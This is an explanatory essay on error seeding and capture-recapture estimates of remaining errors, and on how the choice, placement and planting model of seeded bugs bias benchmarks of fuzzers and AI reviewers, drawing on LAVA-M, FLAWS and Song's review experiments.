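If one reader notices 30 misprints, the other notices 24, and 18 of these are the same, there are about 40 in total. Together the readers have noticed 36, so about four remain. This argument is informal, but *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives a rigorous theorem for it.

Polya's method avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble natural ones, but it goes wrong when some misprints are harder to see than others. Suppose a book has 20 easy misprints, which each reader notices 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each notices 20% of the time. Each reader finds about 22, and they have about 17 in common. The formula gives a total of 28 or 29, which implies that one or two misprints remain, when about 13 actually do. The readers' finds overlap so much because both mostly find the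 easy misprints. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that models which ignore such differences can be extremely misleading.

Mills's method works in this case. If the seeder plants 40 misprints, half of them easy and half hard, one reader will find about 22 planted misprints and 22 natural ones, and the estimate is 22 × 40 / 22 = 40, which is correct. The planted errors have to be as easy to find on average as the natural ones, but individual errors can vary in difficulty.

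### When natural errors are harder to find

This condition often fails, as the measured differences between planted and natural errors show. Let r be the verifier's detection rate on natural errors divided by its rate on planted errors. The corrected estimate is:

N ≈ nS / (rs)

If the verifier in the hospital example finds natural errors half as often as planted ones, r is 0.5. Its recall on natural errors is then 40% instead of 80%, so the 24 natural errors it found come from a total of 60, and 36 remain instead of 6. The table shows the same findings under other values of r.

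| r | Recall on natural errors | Natural errors in total | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 30 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 37.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 120 | 96 |

When r differs from 1, the estimate of remaining errors is off by a much larger percentage than the estimate of the total, and this gap widens as verifiers improve. In Mahmud's matched chip designs, AI models missed 1.8% of planted bugs and 5.6% of natural ones, so r was about 0.96. Mills's formula would have underestimated the total number of natural bugs by only 4%, but its estimate of the number still undetected would have been less than a third of the true figure.

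Measuring r directly requires documents whose natural errors are all known. A company could use old reports that have been through years of audits and corrections, then assume that r is the same for new ones. That assumption may fail if the new reports come from different authors or the company has changed its verifier.

Another approach is to match the planted errors to the natural ones in difficulty. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example with 1,900 natural errors and 100 planted ones. In both groups, 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. The tester finds 580 errors, including 24 easy and five medium planted ones. The formula gives 580 × 100 / 29 = 2,000 errors including the planted ones, which is the correct total even though the tester finds no hard errors.

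It works only because the seeder knew the proportions in advance. A tester who has never found a hard error has no obvious way to learn that hard errors make up 10% of the total. If the seeder had planted only easy and medium errors, the omission would not have shown up in the results.

### How wide is the margin of error?

Even if r is exactly 1, chance affects how many planted and natural errors a verifier finds. One way to calculate a range for the total number of errors, planted and natural together, is to try different values. For each value, the expected number of planted errors among the 64 findings is 64 × 50 divided by that value. The range includes every value for which the observed 40 would not be surprising.

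For the hospital reports, this gives a 95% range of about 75 to 89 errors. Subtracting the 50 planted ones leaves 25 to 39 natural errors, so between one and 15 remain. The estimate of six is therefore rough, even with 50 planted errors and a verifier that finds most of them.

With less overlap between the marked errors and the errors a tester finds, the range can be too wide to use. In another example from the 1977 report, a program has 25 marked errors, and a tester finds 25 errors, four of them marked. If the marked errors are planted, the other 21 are natural. The simple formula then estimates 131 natural errors in total, with a 90% range of 63 to 303.

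The simple formula also tends to give too high a figure in small samples, and it fails completely if the verifier finds no planted errors, because it then divides by zero. The report gives a modified version that is nearly unbiased as long as some overlap is almost certain. With F for the total number of errors found, planted and natural, it is:

N ≈ (F + 1)(S + 1) / (s + 1) − 1 − S

This lowers the estimate from 131 to 109 in the small example, but hardly changes it in the hospital one. In *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) worked out confidence limits for Mills's method, both for fixed-size tests and for sequential tests, where the tester decides along the way when to stop.

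Another problem is that the formula implies no natural errors remain whenever a verifier finds every planted error. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes a variant of Mills's method for this case, in which testing continues until all the planted errors are found. Suppose a tester plants 19 errors and finds all of them without finding a natural one. If the program did contain a natural error that was just as easy to find, there would be 20 errors in all, and the natural one would have a one in 20 chance of being found last. The tester can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, the idea that such an error exists.

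These calculations account only for chance. If natural errors are half as easy to find as planted ones, the hospital reports contain 60 of them, far above the range of 25 to 39. Planting more errors would narrow that range without moving it toward 60.

### Independence and correct matching

Mills's method also assumes that the errors don't affect one another. But a planted error can hide a natural one, or a reader checking a suspicious planted figure may notice a natural error next to it. As with recall, errors that share a host also widen the true margin of error.

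The two readers in Polya's method also have to be independent. If they discuss their findings, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If one looks for wrong numbers and the other for bad grammar, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. Two AI models' lists may overlap too much even without any contact between the models, because similar training could lead them to miss the same errors.

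Both methods need an accurate count of what the verifier found. Mistakes in the count have different effects on the hospital estimate:

- **False alarms counted as natural errors.** If eight of the 24 findings were false alarms, n is really 16. The total falls from 30 to 20, and the number remaining from six to four.
- **Planted errors wrongly counted as found.** If a lenient matcher credited the verifier with 40 planted errors when it had found only 32, the total rises to 37.5, and 13.5 remain.
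- **Planted errors that aren't errors.** If five of the ten that the verifier missed were harmless changes, S is really 45. The total falls to 27, and three remain.

An expert therefore has to check the unmatched findings before any of them count towards n.

### What happened when researchers tested the method

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a direct test of Mills's assumptions. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task and made 408 copies with one planted error in each. They ran the programs and measured how long each error took to cause a failure.

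Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find. The researchers took this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. However, planted errors of the same type differed widely in difficulty, so a seeder can't match the difficulty of natural errors just by matching their types. Some planted errors accidentally corrected a natural error. The test involved running programs, so it doesn't show whether planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones when someone reads the code.

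*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that people tend to plant simple faults, and that seeding has given good estimates of the remaining easy errors but poor estimates of the hard ones. This is a problem for most users because hard errors are the most likely to survive checking.

The most detailed evidence on software inspections, in which people read a document and list its defects, concerns the overlap between the defects that different inspectors find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects. These were natural errors that people had found while writing or using the documents, and researchers had put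 them back before the inspections.

Six to eight people had inspected each document separately. For every possible team of two to six inspectors, Briand and colleagues estimated the number of defects from the overlap between the members' lists of defects, then compared the estimate with the known number. They tried six estimators, some of which allow for differences in inspectors' skill or in how hard defects are to find.

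The estimates were generally too low. The team considered an estimator accurate enough if its typical error was at most 20% and it produced no extreme results. No estimator met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the estimator the team eventually recommended was typically 27% too low, and the worst estimate from any method was 15 times the true number. Results were better with four or more inspectors, especially for estimators that allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

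Briand and colleagues also tried to correct the estimates using the average error from other inspections, which is similar to measuring r on old documents and applying it to new ones. They found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a correction based on past experience. But their inspectors looked for spelling and grammar mistakes, which probably vary less between documents than defects in software specifications do.

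The NASA results come from only eight documents, in four related pairs, and they don't measure the accuracy of Mills's own formula. But they show that the overlap method underestimates the number of defects in practice. Underestimating does more harm than overestimating, because a team that believes few defects remain may stop inspecting too early.

### Why a comparison can survive when the estimate fails

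A verifier's recall on natural errors is r times its recall on planted ones. Suppose verifier A finds 80% of planted errors and verifier B finds 60%. If r is 0.5 for both, they find 40% and 30% of natural errors, so A still finds a third more than B. This comparison doesn't require knowing r, because r cancels when one recall is divided by the other, provided it is the same for both verifiers. It doesn't cancel in the estimate of remaining errors. If A has found 24 natural errors, the estimate is six remaining when r is 1 and 36 when r is 0.5.

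The ranking can hold even if r differs somewhat between the verifiers. A stays ahead unless B's r is more than a third higher than A's. If r is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, for example, B finds 42% of natural errors and A only 40%. When verifiers score closer together on planted errors, a much smaller difference in r can reverse their order. Even when the order is right, a buyer may overestimate the lead. If r is 0.5 for both, a gap of 20 percentage points on planted errors is only 10 points on natural ones, and the better verifier may no longer be worth a higher price.

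The natural errors in the hosts provide a partial check. If both verifiers read the same reports, the total number of natural errors is the same for both, so it also cancels out when their recalls are compared. Suppose experts confirm 24 natural errors among A's findings and 18 among B's. A's recall on natural errors is then a third higher than B's, as on the planted errors, which suggests that r is about equal for the two. If B had found 26, the planted errors would be favouring A. With counts this small, chance could produce either result, so the check needs many more confirmed natural errors to settle a close comparison.

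## How can the choice of error types and positions favour one method?

Two verifiers can swap places when nothing changes except the mix of planted errors. A method's overall recall is an average over the types of error in the corpus, weighted by how common each type is:

- overall recall = sum over all types of (the type's share of the corpus × the method's recall on that type)

Suppose method A finds 90% of numerical slips but only 20% of contradictions, while method B finds 60% of both. B scores 60% on any mix, but A's score depends on how many of the planted errors are slips:

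- 80% slips: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%
- 30% slips: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

Method A leads by 16 points on the first corpus and trails by 19 on the second. The ranking reverses when slips make up about 57% of the errors.

A builder who plants mostly slips, because a program can make them easily, would therefore favour A without meaning to. This is a form of **placement bias**, which occurs when the choice of what to plant, where, or by whom makes a method score higher or lower than it would on the errors found in use. If 80% of the errors in use really are slips, A would lead there too. If one method does better on every type of error, the mix can change the size of its lead but not which method leads.

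The choice of hosts can have the same effect. In a study by Garg, Khan and colleagues, AI models repaired real security flaws more often than artificial ones. The study used 41 artificial versions of 15 real flaws, but 28 of the 41 were versions of only four flaws. Each of those four counts once among the real flaws and between five and ten times among the artificial ones. If the four happen to be hard to repair, the artificial set will look harder even if every artificial flaw is as hard as its original. Comparing each real flaw with the average of its artificial versions would remove this effect.

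### LAVA's four-byte triggers

Researchers who test fuzzers have years of experience with placement bias. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and looks for crashes. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a system that can plant thousands of security bugs in C programs to measure how many such tools miss.

LAVA runs the host program on a sample file and tracks how it uses each byte. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them doesn't affect what the program does. It then adds code that corrupts a later step, such as copying a block of memory, only if four of those bytes have a particular value. In one example, the first four bytes of the file must spell "lava". Each bug comes with a file that triggers it, which proves that the bug is real.

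Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, so a fuzzer that guesses at random will almost never hit the right one. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues noted that this difficulty depends on how the seeder writes the comparison. If the program checked the four bytes one at a time, a fuzzer that detects when it has reached new code could guess each byte separately, in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. The researchers advised using a variety of triggers in any full-scale evaluation.

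In their first test set of 69 bugs, which tool found more depended on how many input values would trigger the bug. They tried a fuzzer and a tool based on symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would lead to a given point in the program. Of the 12 bugs that needed one exact value, the fuzzer found none and the symbolic tool found one. Of the 14 bugs that any of about two million values would trigger, the fuzzer found 11 and the symbolic tool found three.

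The second set, LAVA-M, became the standard. It has 2,265 bugs in four small Linux programs, and only one exact four-byte value triggers each bug. The table compares the original results with those in *Angora* (2018), which introduced a fuzzer of that name.

| Program | Planted bugs | Fuzzer, 2016 | Symbolic tool, 2016 | Angora, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniq | 28 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| base64 | 44 | 7 | 9 | 44 |
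| md5sum | 57 | 2 | 0 | 57 |
| who | 2,136 | 0 | 18 | 1,443 |
| Total | 2,265 | 16 | 27 | 1,572 |

Even the 2016 ranking depends on how the planted bugs are distributed across programs. The symbolic tool found more bugs overall, but 94% of the planted bugs are in *who*. If each program counts equally, the fuzzer ranks higher, with an average recall of about 11% compared with about 5% for the symbolic tool.

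The two tools together found 41 bugs, or 1.8%. NYU Tandon's announcement of the research, *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, claims that many popular bug finders detect "merely 2 percent" of vulnerabilities, probably based on this result. But the published experiment covered only two tools and one kind of trigger.

Both tools found few of LAVA's bugs, and they had only two finds in common. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took the small overlap as a sign that the bugs were not tailored to a particular strategy. But when both tools do badly, a small overlap doesn't rule out a third strategy that would find nearly all the bugs.

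### How fuzzers caught up

Developers soon built fuzzers that could get past the four-byte comparison. Two of them, VUzzer and Steelix, copied the expected value into the input. Steelix found almost all the bugs in *base64* but only 194 of the 2,136 in *who*, partly because some programs compare a value calculated from the input rather than one copied from it. Angora tracks which input bytes affect a comparison and adjusts them step by step to bring the two compared values closer together. Besides the 1,572 bugs in the table, it found 103 that LAVA's creators had planted but could not trigger themselves.

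Some developers adapted their tools to the test set. *NEUZZ* (2018) describes a fuzzer guided by a neural network. Its developers added custom code to monitor the four-byte checks. They also shortened the sample file for *md5sum*, as LAVA's creators had suggested, which made fuzzing much more effective. The fuzzer in *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) found 2,229 bugs in *who* within 24 hours, which is more than the official total because the count includes unlisted bugs.

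A much simpler method worked almost as well. In *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018), moyix, one of LAVA's creators, gave the fuzzer AFL a dictionary of constants extracted from the program under test, which include the values that trigger the planted bugs. With an hour per program, AFL found nearly all the bugs in the three smaller programs. On *who*, with a few more adjustments and 24 hours, it found 1,731 bugs (81%), and the best combination of techniques found 93.7%. These were single runs, but apart from Angora, no published tool had done better than AFL with a dictionary. moyix suspected that this was due more to the dataset than to the tools.

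Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, measured how a dictionary affects the detection of newer planted bugs, mostly made with LAVA. AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. A new fuzzer could therefore show a huge advantage over AFL if AFL ran without a dictionary, but only a small one if AFL had one.

Angora also did better than AFL on real programs, so its lead wasn't only an artefact of the planted bugs. On LAVA-M, it found about 157 times as many bugs as AFL, which found 10 without a dictionary. On eight widely used programs without planted bugs, Angora produced about four times as many distinct crashes (175 against 41). Even that comparison is rough, because one bug can cause many crashes that look different. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a common way of counting distinct crashes gave 57,044 for just nine bugs.

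### What LAVA's bugs left untested

A fuzzer has to reach the faulty code before it can trigger a bug there, but LAVA-M hardly tests this ability. In *SAVIOR* (2019), every fuzzer reached the code containing the planted bugs almost at once, and the tools differed only in how well they solved the comparisons.

LAVA can plant bugs only in code that runs when a program processes a sample file. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues found possible positions from the beginning to the end of a run, but a run on one file may use only a small part of a program. In tshark, which analyses network traffic, the possible positions involved only 122 of 1,272 source files.

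Bundt and colleagues measured how close planted bugs were to code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In three programs, 172 of 204 planted bugs (84%) were at most one step away. The same study included at least 50 previously reported natural bugs, and eight fuzzers found none of them in more than 80 years of computing time.

The zero exaggerates the contrast, because most of the natural bugs would show up only with a memory-checking tool that the team had not switched on, and all 17 in one program required command-line options that the test didn't use. Two natural bugs in the program *file* are a fairer comparison. A fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the easily reached code to reach either one, whereas every planted bug in *file* was at most one step away from that code.

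LAVA's bugs also put static analysers, which look for bugs by examining code without running it, at a disadvantage. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) reports a test of two static analysers, Infer and the Clang Static Analyzer, on LAVA's first test set. Infer gave no warnings at the planted bugs. Clang gave warnings at the right place in 11 of 69 programs, but these had nothing to do with the planted bug. The paper concludes that LAVA is biased towards testing fuzzers. An AI model that reads source code would have an advantage, because LAVA's added code calls functions named "lava_set" and "lava_get", which a simple text search could find.

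LAVA's developers tried to make the triggers harder to satisfy. In one newer version, a bug triggers when three input values, x, y and z, make xy − z equal a set constant. Several fuzzers avoided this difficulty by setting y to 1 and z to 0, or both x and y to 0, which turns the equation back into a simple comparison.

*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) also found large differences between artificial and real vulnerabilities. Bundt and colleagues advised against using LAVA-M in future evaluations and recommended planting bugs with more complex triggers, further from easily reached code. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* proposed combining a fixed test set with a part that changes often, so that developers can't tune their tools to known bugs. It warned that tools can still adapt to the seeding procedure if every new set uses the same one.

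### When the verifier has the seeder's checklist

A verifier also gains an advantage if its instructions list the same kinds of error that the seeder planted. The review prompt in Song's corpus of AI-written code, tutorials and scripts asked for five checks:

- whether the facts are right
- whether the work contradicts itself
- whether it would function in its intended setting
- whether a reader could misinterpret it
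- whether anything important is missing

The five types of planted error closely match these five checks, so a reviewer with this prompt is told to look for the kinds of error that were planted. Its recall may be lower on errors that fit none of the categories. The overlap also makes it unfair to compare this reviewer with one asked only to find mistakes.

Comparisons between reviewers that share the checklist are much safer. For example, the checklist can't easily explain a difference in results between two fresh-session reviewers if the only other difference is that one also sees the original request for the work. A small bias could remain if one method follows instructions more closely than the other.

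The comparison between fresh-session and same-session review is less clear. Song's protocol specifies the five checks for fresh-session review, but describes ordinary self-review as asking a model to "please review what you just wrote". If same-session reviewers received only that request, the checklist should have favoured the fresh-session reviewers. But the fresh-session reviewers had slightly lower recall (27.1% against 28.3%), so the checklist may have hidden a disadvantage of fresh-session review.

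Benchmark builders can measure the effect by planting some errors of types that the checklist leaves out. Suppose a prompt with the checklist finds 50% of errors of the listed types and 20% of the others, while an open-ended prompt finds 40% of both. On a corpus with only listed types, the checklist prompt leads by ten points. If a third of the errors in real use are of unlisted types, both prompts find 40% of them overall.

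### Position in a long document

Position can affect recall for AI models that read text, too. According to Song, Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models use the middle of a long input less than its beginning and end. In 2025, Hong and colleagues found that the performance of 18 models declined, often unevenly, as inputs grew longer. These findings are about long inputs in general and don't show how recall on planted errors varies by position, so a benchmark builder has to measure that for the verifiers under test.

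Suppose verifier C reads a whole report at once and finds 80% of the errors in the first and last thirds but only 50% of those in the middle. Verifier D reads it in short passages and finds 65% of the errors in every third. If the errors are spread evenly, C finds more of them overall, 70% to D's 65%. If 60% of the errors are in the middle third, C finds only 62% and D leads.

For contradictions, the distance between the two conflicting passages also matters. Several AI verifiers, including Google's PAT, divide a paper into segments. Suppose a verifier reads ten-page segments separately and never compares them. If the segment boundaries fall at random, two passages two pages apart will be in the same segment 80% of the time, and passages eight pages apart only 20%. If the hospital report has its summary on page 2 and its admissions table on page 12, they can never be in the same segment,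 so this verifier can't catch the altered admissions figure.

Planting contradictory statements within a page or two of each other favours verifiers that read in segments, while spreading them across the document favours verifiers that read everything at once. PAT merges the reviews of its segments, which may recover some of the distant contradictions, so benchmark builders should test the complete system instead of assuming that it misses them all.

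### Positions chosen to defeat a detector

BUGFARM, the seeding tool that Eslamloo and Roy mention, creates a bias in the other direction by picking locations that should be hard for a detector. This helps find a detector's weaknesses, but it can make comparisons with other detectors unfair.

In an extreme hypothetical case, two detectors each find 70% of 1,000 candidate bugs, and their misses are unrelated. If the seeder keeps only the 300 bugs that the first detector misses, the first detector's recall falls to zero, while the second still finds about 210 of the 300, or 70%. Removing errors that one AI model finds easy similarly puts that model at a disadvantage if it is also one of the verifiers being tested.

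### Declaring the distribution and reweighting the results

Builders can prevent much of this bias by deciding in advance how to distribute the errors and then drawing the positions at random. They also need to define "at random" precisely. Suppose the hospital report has 40 pages and 400 numbers, and 300 of the numbers are in tables that fill ten pages. Drawing from all 400 numbers puts 75% of the errors in the tables on average, while drawing a page first and then a number on it puts 25% there.

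An error's position should also be independent of its type. If all the numerical slips are near the beginning and all the contradictions near the end, nobody can tell whether a verifier is worse at detecting contradictions or at detecting errors late in a document. Builders should report the distribution again after the validity checks, because these can remove far more errors of one type than of another, as the filters in FLAWS did.

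Reporting recall by type and position lets readers apply the formula to their own mix of errors. The table covers four of Song's review methods. The first five rows are Song's figures for recall on each type, and the last three are calculated from them. In the final two rows, one type makes up 60% of the errors and the other four make up 10% each.

| Error type or mix | Fresh session | Fresh session with the original request | Same session | Same session, second review |
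|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 48% | 41% | 50% | 40% |
| Contradiction | 37% | 31% | 35% | 31% |
| Unsuited to its setting | 13% | 9% | 18% | 16% |
| Open to misreading | 19% | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Something missing | 19% | 13% | 20% | 14% |
| **Equal mix** | 27.2% | 21.6% | 28.2% | 22.6% |
| **Mostly contradictions** | 32.1% | 26.3% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| **Mostly unsuited to setting** | 20.1% | 15.3% | 23.1% | 19.3% |

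Fresh-session review did better on all five types without the original request than with it, so no mix of these types would reverse that order. Its lead over a second same-session review falls from 4.6 points to 0.8 when most errors are unsuited to their setting. Whether fresh-session or single same-session review does better depends on the mix, but the differences are small. Each type has only 30 planted errors, and Song didn't test the differences by type for significance.

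The severity of the errors matters too. Fresh-session review found more of the critical errors (40% vs 32%), while same-session review found more of the minor ones (22% vs 18%). These differences are also untested, but planting only critical errors could have led to a different conclusion than planting only minor ones.

Nobody knows the exact mix of natural errors in use, but benchmark builders can report results for several plausible mixes and give the point at which the ranking of the methods changes. In the example with methods A and B, a buyer who expects slips to make up 70% to 90% of errors can choose A without knowing the exact share, but a buyer who expects 40% to 70% can't choose on recall alone.

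When results will be reweighted to match other mixes of errors, planting equal numbers of each type is often better than imitating one expected mix, because reweighted results are unreliable when they depend on a type with few planted errors. For example, FLAWS contains 19 errors that concern reported results. If a verifier finds about 40% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points, and an estimate for a mix made up mostly of such errors would have most of that uncertainty.

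Reweighting also can't make up for error types or positions missing from the corpus. Every bug in LAVA-M depends on a four-byte comparison, so its results can't be reweighted to estimate how a fuzzer would do on bugs with other triggers.

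## Does it matter which AI model plants or screens the errors?

Two AI models can plant the same types of error in the same places and still produce tests that rank verifiers differently. In many benchmarks, one of the verifiers is the model that planted the errors, or a model from the same company. This could unfairly raise or lower that verifier's score.

### Shared knowledge and shared blind spots

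A model can plant only errors that it can think of, so errors that its whole model family lacks the knowledge to recognize would never enter the corpus, although real authors make them. To deliberately miscalculate a hospital's average stay by dividing by patients instead of admissions, the model has to know that admissions are the right denominator. A verifier from the same family has probably learned from similar data, so it is likely to know this too. This shared knowledge would raise the family's recall relative to other verifiers.

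Shared misconceptions would have the same effect. Suppose a seeder replaces a formula with one that it mistakes for a false one. The ground-truth record then lists a correct formula as an error. A related verifier may make the same mistake and get credit for flagging the formula, while a verifier that correctly accepts it loses a point.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Because the seeder makes the change itself, it can plant an error that it would miss as a reader. When instructed to make the error read naturally, the model writes something it would judge plausible, and a related verifier may accept the sentence for the same reason.

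Studies of natural errors show that models have their own blind spots. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model gave the same wrong answer to a question 16 times. They asked each model whether its own answers were true and measured how well the replies separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 on science questions when its wrong answers varied and 0.63 when it always repeated the same one.

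Other models often avoid these repeated mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B kept giving the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did so. Tan and colleagues also detected more of a model's repeated errors when they added signals from inside a second model. The second model's size mattered more than its family. For errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the detection score rose from 0.825 to 0.836 with a small Qwen model and 0.845 with a small Llama model, but to 0.869 and 0.879 with large ones.

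Different companies' models still share many errors. Song reports that Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models in 2025 and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models' errors were more alike. The 60% figure is compatible with the 9.6%, which also counts questions that the second model got right. These findings suggest that choosing a seeder from another company may not remove shared blind spots, especially among the most accurate models.

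### FLAWS by planting model

FLAWS allows a direct comparison for planted errors because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each planted some of the errors and were also among the five verifiers. The table shows the share of errors each verifier found within ten guesses. Asterisks mark verifiers checking errors they had planted themselves.

| Verifier | 448 errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 265 errors planted by GPT-5 | Difference |
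|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9%* | −13.1 points |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | −11.0 points |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | −6.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | −9.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4%* | 13.6% | −9.8 points |

GPT-5's errors were harder than Gemini's for every verifier, including GPT-5. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini, the two models that planted errors, did clearly better or worse on its own errors than the other verifiers' results would predict. GPT-5's recall dropped the most in percentage points between Gemini's errors and its own, but it also started from the highest score. Its recall on its own errors was 70% of its recall on Gemini's, the same ratio as for the three unrelated verifiers together. Gemini's recall on GPT-5's errors was only 58% of its recall on its own, which might indicate a small advantage on its own errors. But Claude, which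 planted no errors, had a ratio almost as low, at 62%.

This doesn't prove that relatedness has no effect, because some features of FLAWS could have raised or lowered a model's score on the errors it planted. Each planting model discarded the errors that it found itself, which should have lowered its score on the rest and might have offset any advantage from shared knowledge. The planting model also helped decide which findings matched its errors, and it may have accepted findings in its own style more readily. That effect is probably small overall, since the automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

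The number of guesses doesn't explain the result either, because each verifier gave nearly the same number whichever model had planted the errors. However, Gemini typically gave four passages and GPT-5 nine, although the instructions asked for ten, which makes it harder to compare the two as verifiers.

Xi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why GPT-5's errors were harder. GPT-5 may write more difficult errors, or it may have filtered out more of the easy ones. GPT-5 rejected 81% of its valid candidates as too easy, while Gemini rejected 16% of its own. Testing a random sample of both models' errors from before this filter would help separate the two explanations.

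### Stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

How capable the seeding model is could matter as much as which family it comes from. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the answers of all 15. To compare wrong answers, they used only questions that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so that stronger models' mistakes wouldn't come from harder questions.

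Wrong answers from stronger models were harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Part of this gap could be because the verifier and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family. But nearly all the verifiers, whatever their family, generally rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the answers came from stronger models.

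In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, strong models carried an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, while weak models contradicted themselves. Verifiers also accepted slightly more of the strong models' correct answers, so part of the effect may come from verifiers being more likely to accept a strong model's answers, right or wrong.

These were natural errors, made while trying to answer correctly, whereas a seeder deliberately alters someone else's work. Still, a strong seeder may be better at adjusting the surrounding text to fit an altered result, which would make its errors harder for both related and unrelated verifiers to catch.

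*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) provides a corpus that could test this with planted errors. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, received the same instructions and the same C++, Python and Java programs. Each model planted one bug in each of 3,043 programs that already contained human bugs and each of 1,361 corrected programs. This produced 8,808 altered programs, with one version of each program from a strong seeder and one from a weak seeder.

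The published results don't yet show whether the choice of model matters. Granger and colleagues tried the corpus on only 135 programs and compared human, planted and mixed bugs, without separating the results by planting model. Their automatic check covered syntax and compilation, so some planted "bugs" may not change what the program does. Another group could run the accompanying tests to remove these, then compare how verifiers do on each model's remaining bugs. Since both planting models come from OpenAI, we would learn more from that comparison about the effect of a model's strength than about the effect of its family. Granger and colleagues plan to add models such as Claude, Gemini and Llama.

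### When one model writes, plants and reviews

In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 artifacts, planted the errors, and served as the same-model reviewer. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the same material. If relatedness were the main influence, Claude should have done consistently better or worse than the others.

Which model reviewed better depended on the material. When both reviewers saw only the work and not the original request, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7% on code, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 40.7% to 24.5%, and all six setups with another company's model scored higher than all four with Claude.

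Song suggests that Claude may have done well on code because it also wrote the code, so the writer and reviewer shared an understanding of programming patterns. The recall and precision figures fit this explanation only loosely. Shared knowledge of the planted errors should have given Claude higher recall, but GPT-5.4 found slightly more of them in code when it also saw the original request (40.0% against 36.7%). Claude had the higher F1 because a larger share of its findings matched the record of planted errors (46.9% against 35.6%). Each category also has only ten artifacts, and Song didn't test these differences for significance.

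Song also examined whether the two models found the same errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, and both models found 35 of those (41.2%). If their successes had been unrelated, both would have found about 24 errors and both would have missed about 54, instead of 35 and 65, so some errors were probably hard for any model.

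One review by each model covered 56.7% of the errors, while two separate Claude reviews covered 42.7%, a difference of 14 points (95% interval about 7 to 22). GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, which would weaken this result as evidence for using different models. It found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, one review by each model covered 56.6% of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews covered 52.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

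Song gives several reasons why the experiment does not isolate the effect of using a different model:

- Changing the reviewer also changed its ability. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude.
- The reviewers ran in different software with different built-in instructions. GPT-5.4's software could read files in its working folder, and no record shows which folder that was.
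- Song collected the Claude reviews earlier and has no raw output against which to check them.
- The matcher may have treated the models' writing styles differently.

Another limitation is that only Claude planted errors. Even with equally capable reviewers and identical software, the experiment couldn't show whether Claude's results came from having written the material or from having planted the errors. A second set, with GPT-5.4 planting errors in Claude's work, would separate the two effects.

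Mixing models showed no clear benefit in a further check on natural errors. Song reanalysed published results from ReaLMistake, a collection of AI answers with known mistakes. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review from another model changed recall by 0.5 points (95% interval: −1.2 to 2.2). The models and task differed from those in the main experiment, so this result doesn't contradict it.

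### How screening lowers a model's score

When benchmark builders keep only the errors that an AI model misses, the selection itself lowers that model's score. The score rarely drops to zero, because the model may find an error in a later run that it missed during screening.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 errors. Model A finds each of 500 easy ones 90% of the time and each of 500 hard ones 30% of the time, so its recall is 60%. The benchmark's builders run A once and discard the errors it finds, which leaves about 50 easy and 350 hard ones. When A is tested on these, it finds about 45 of the easy ones and 105 of the hard ones, so its recall is now about 37.5%.

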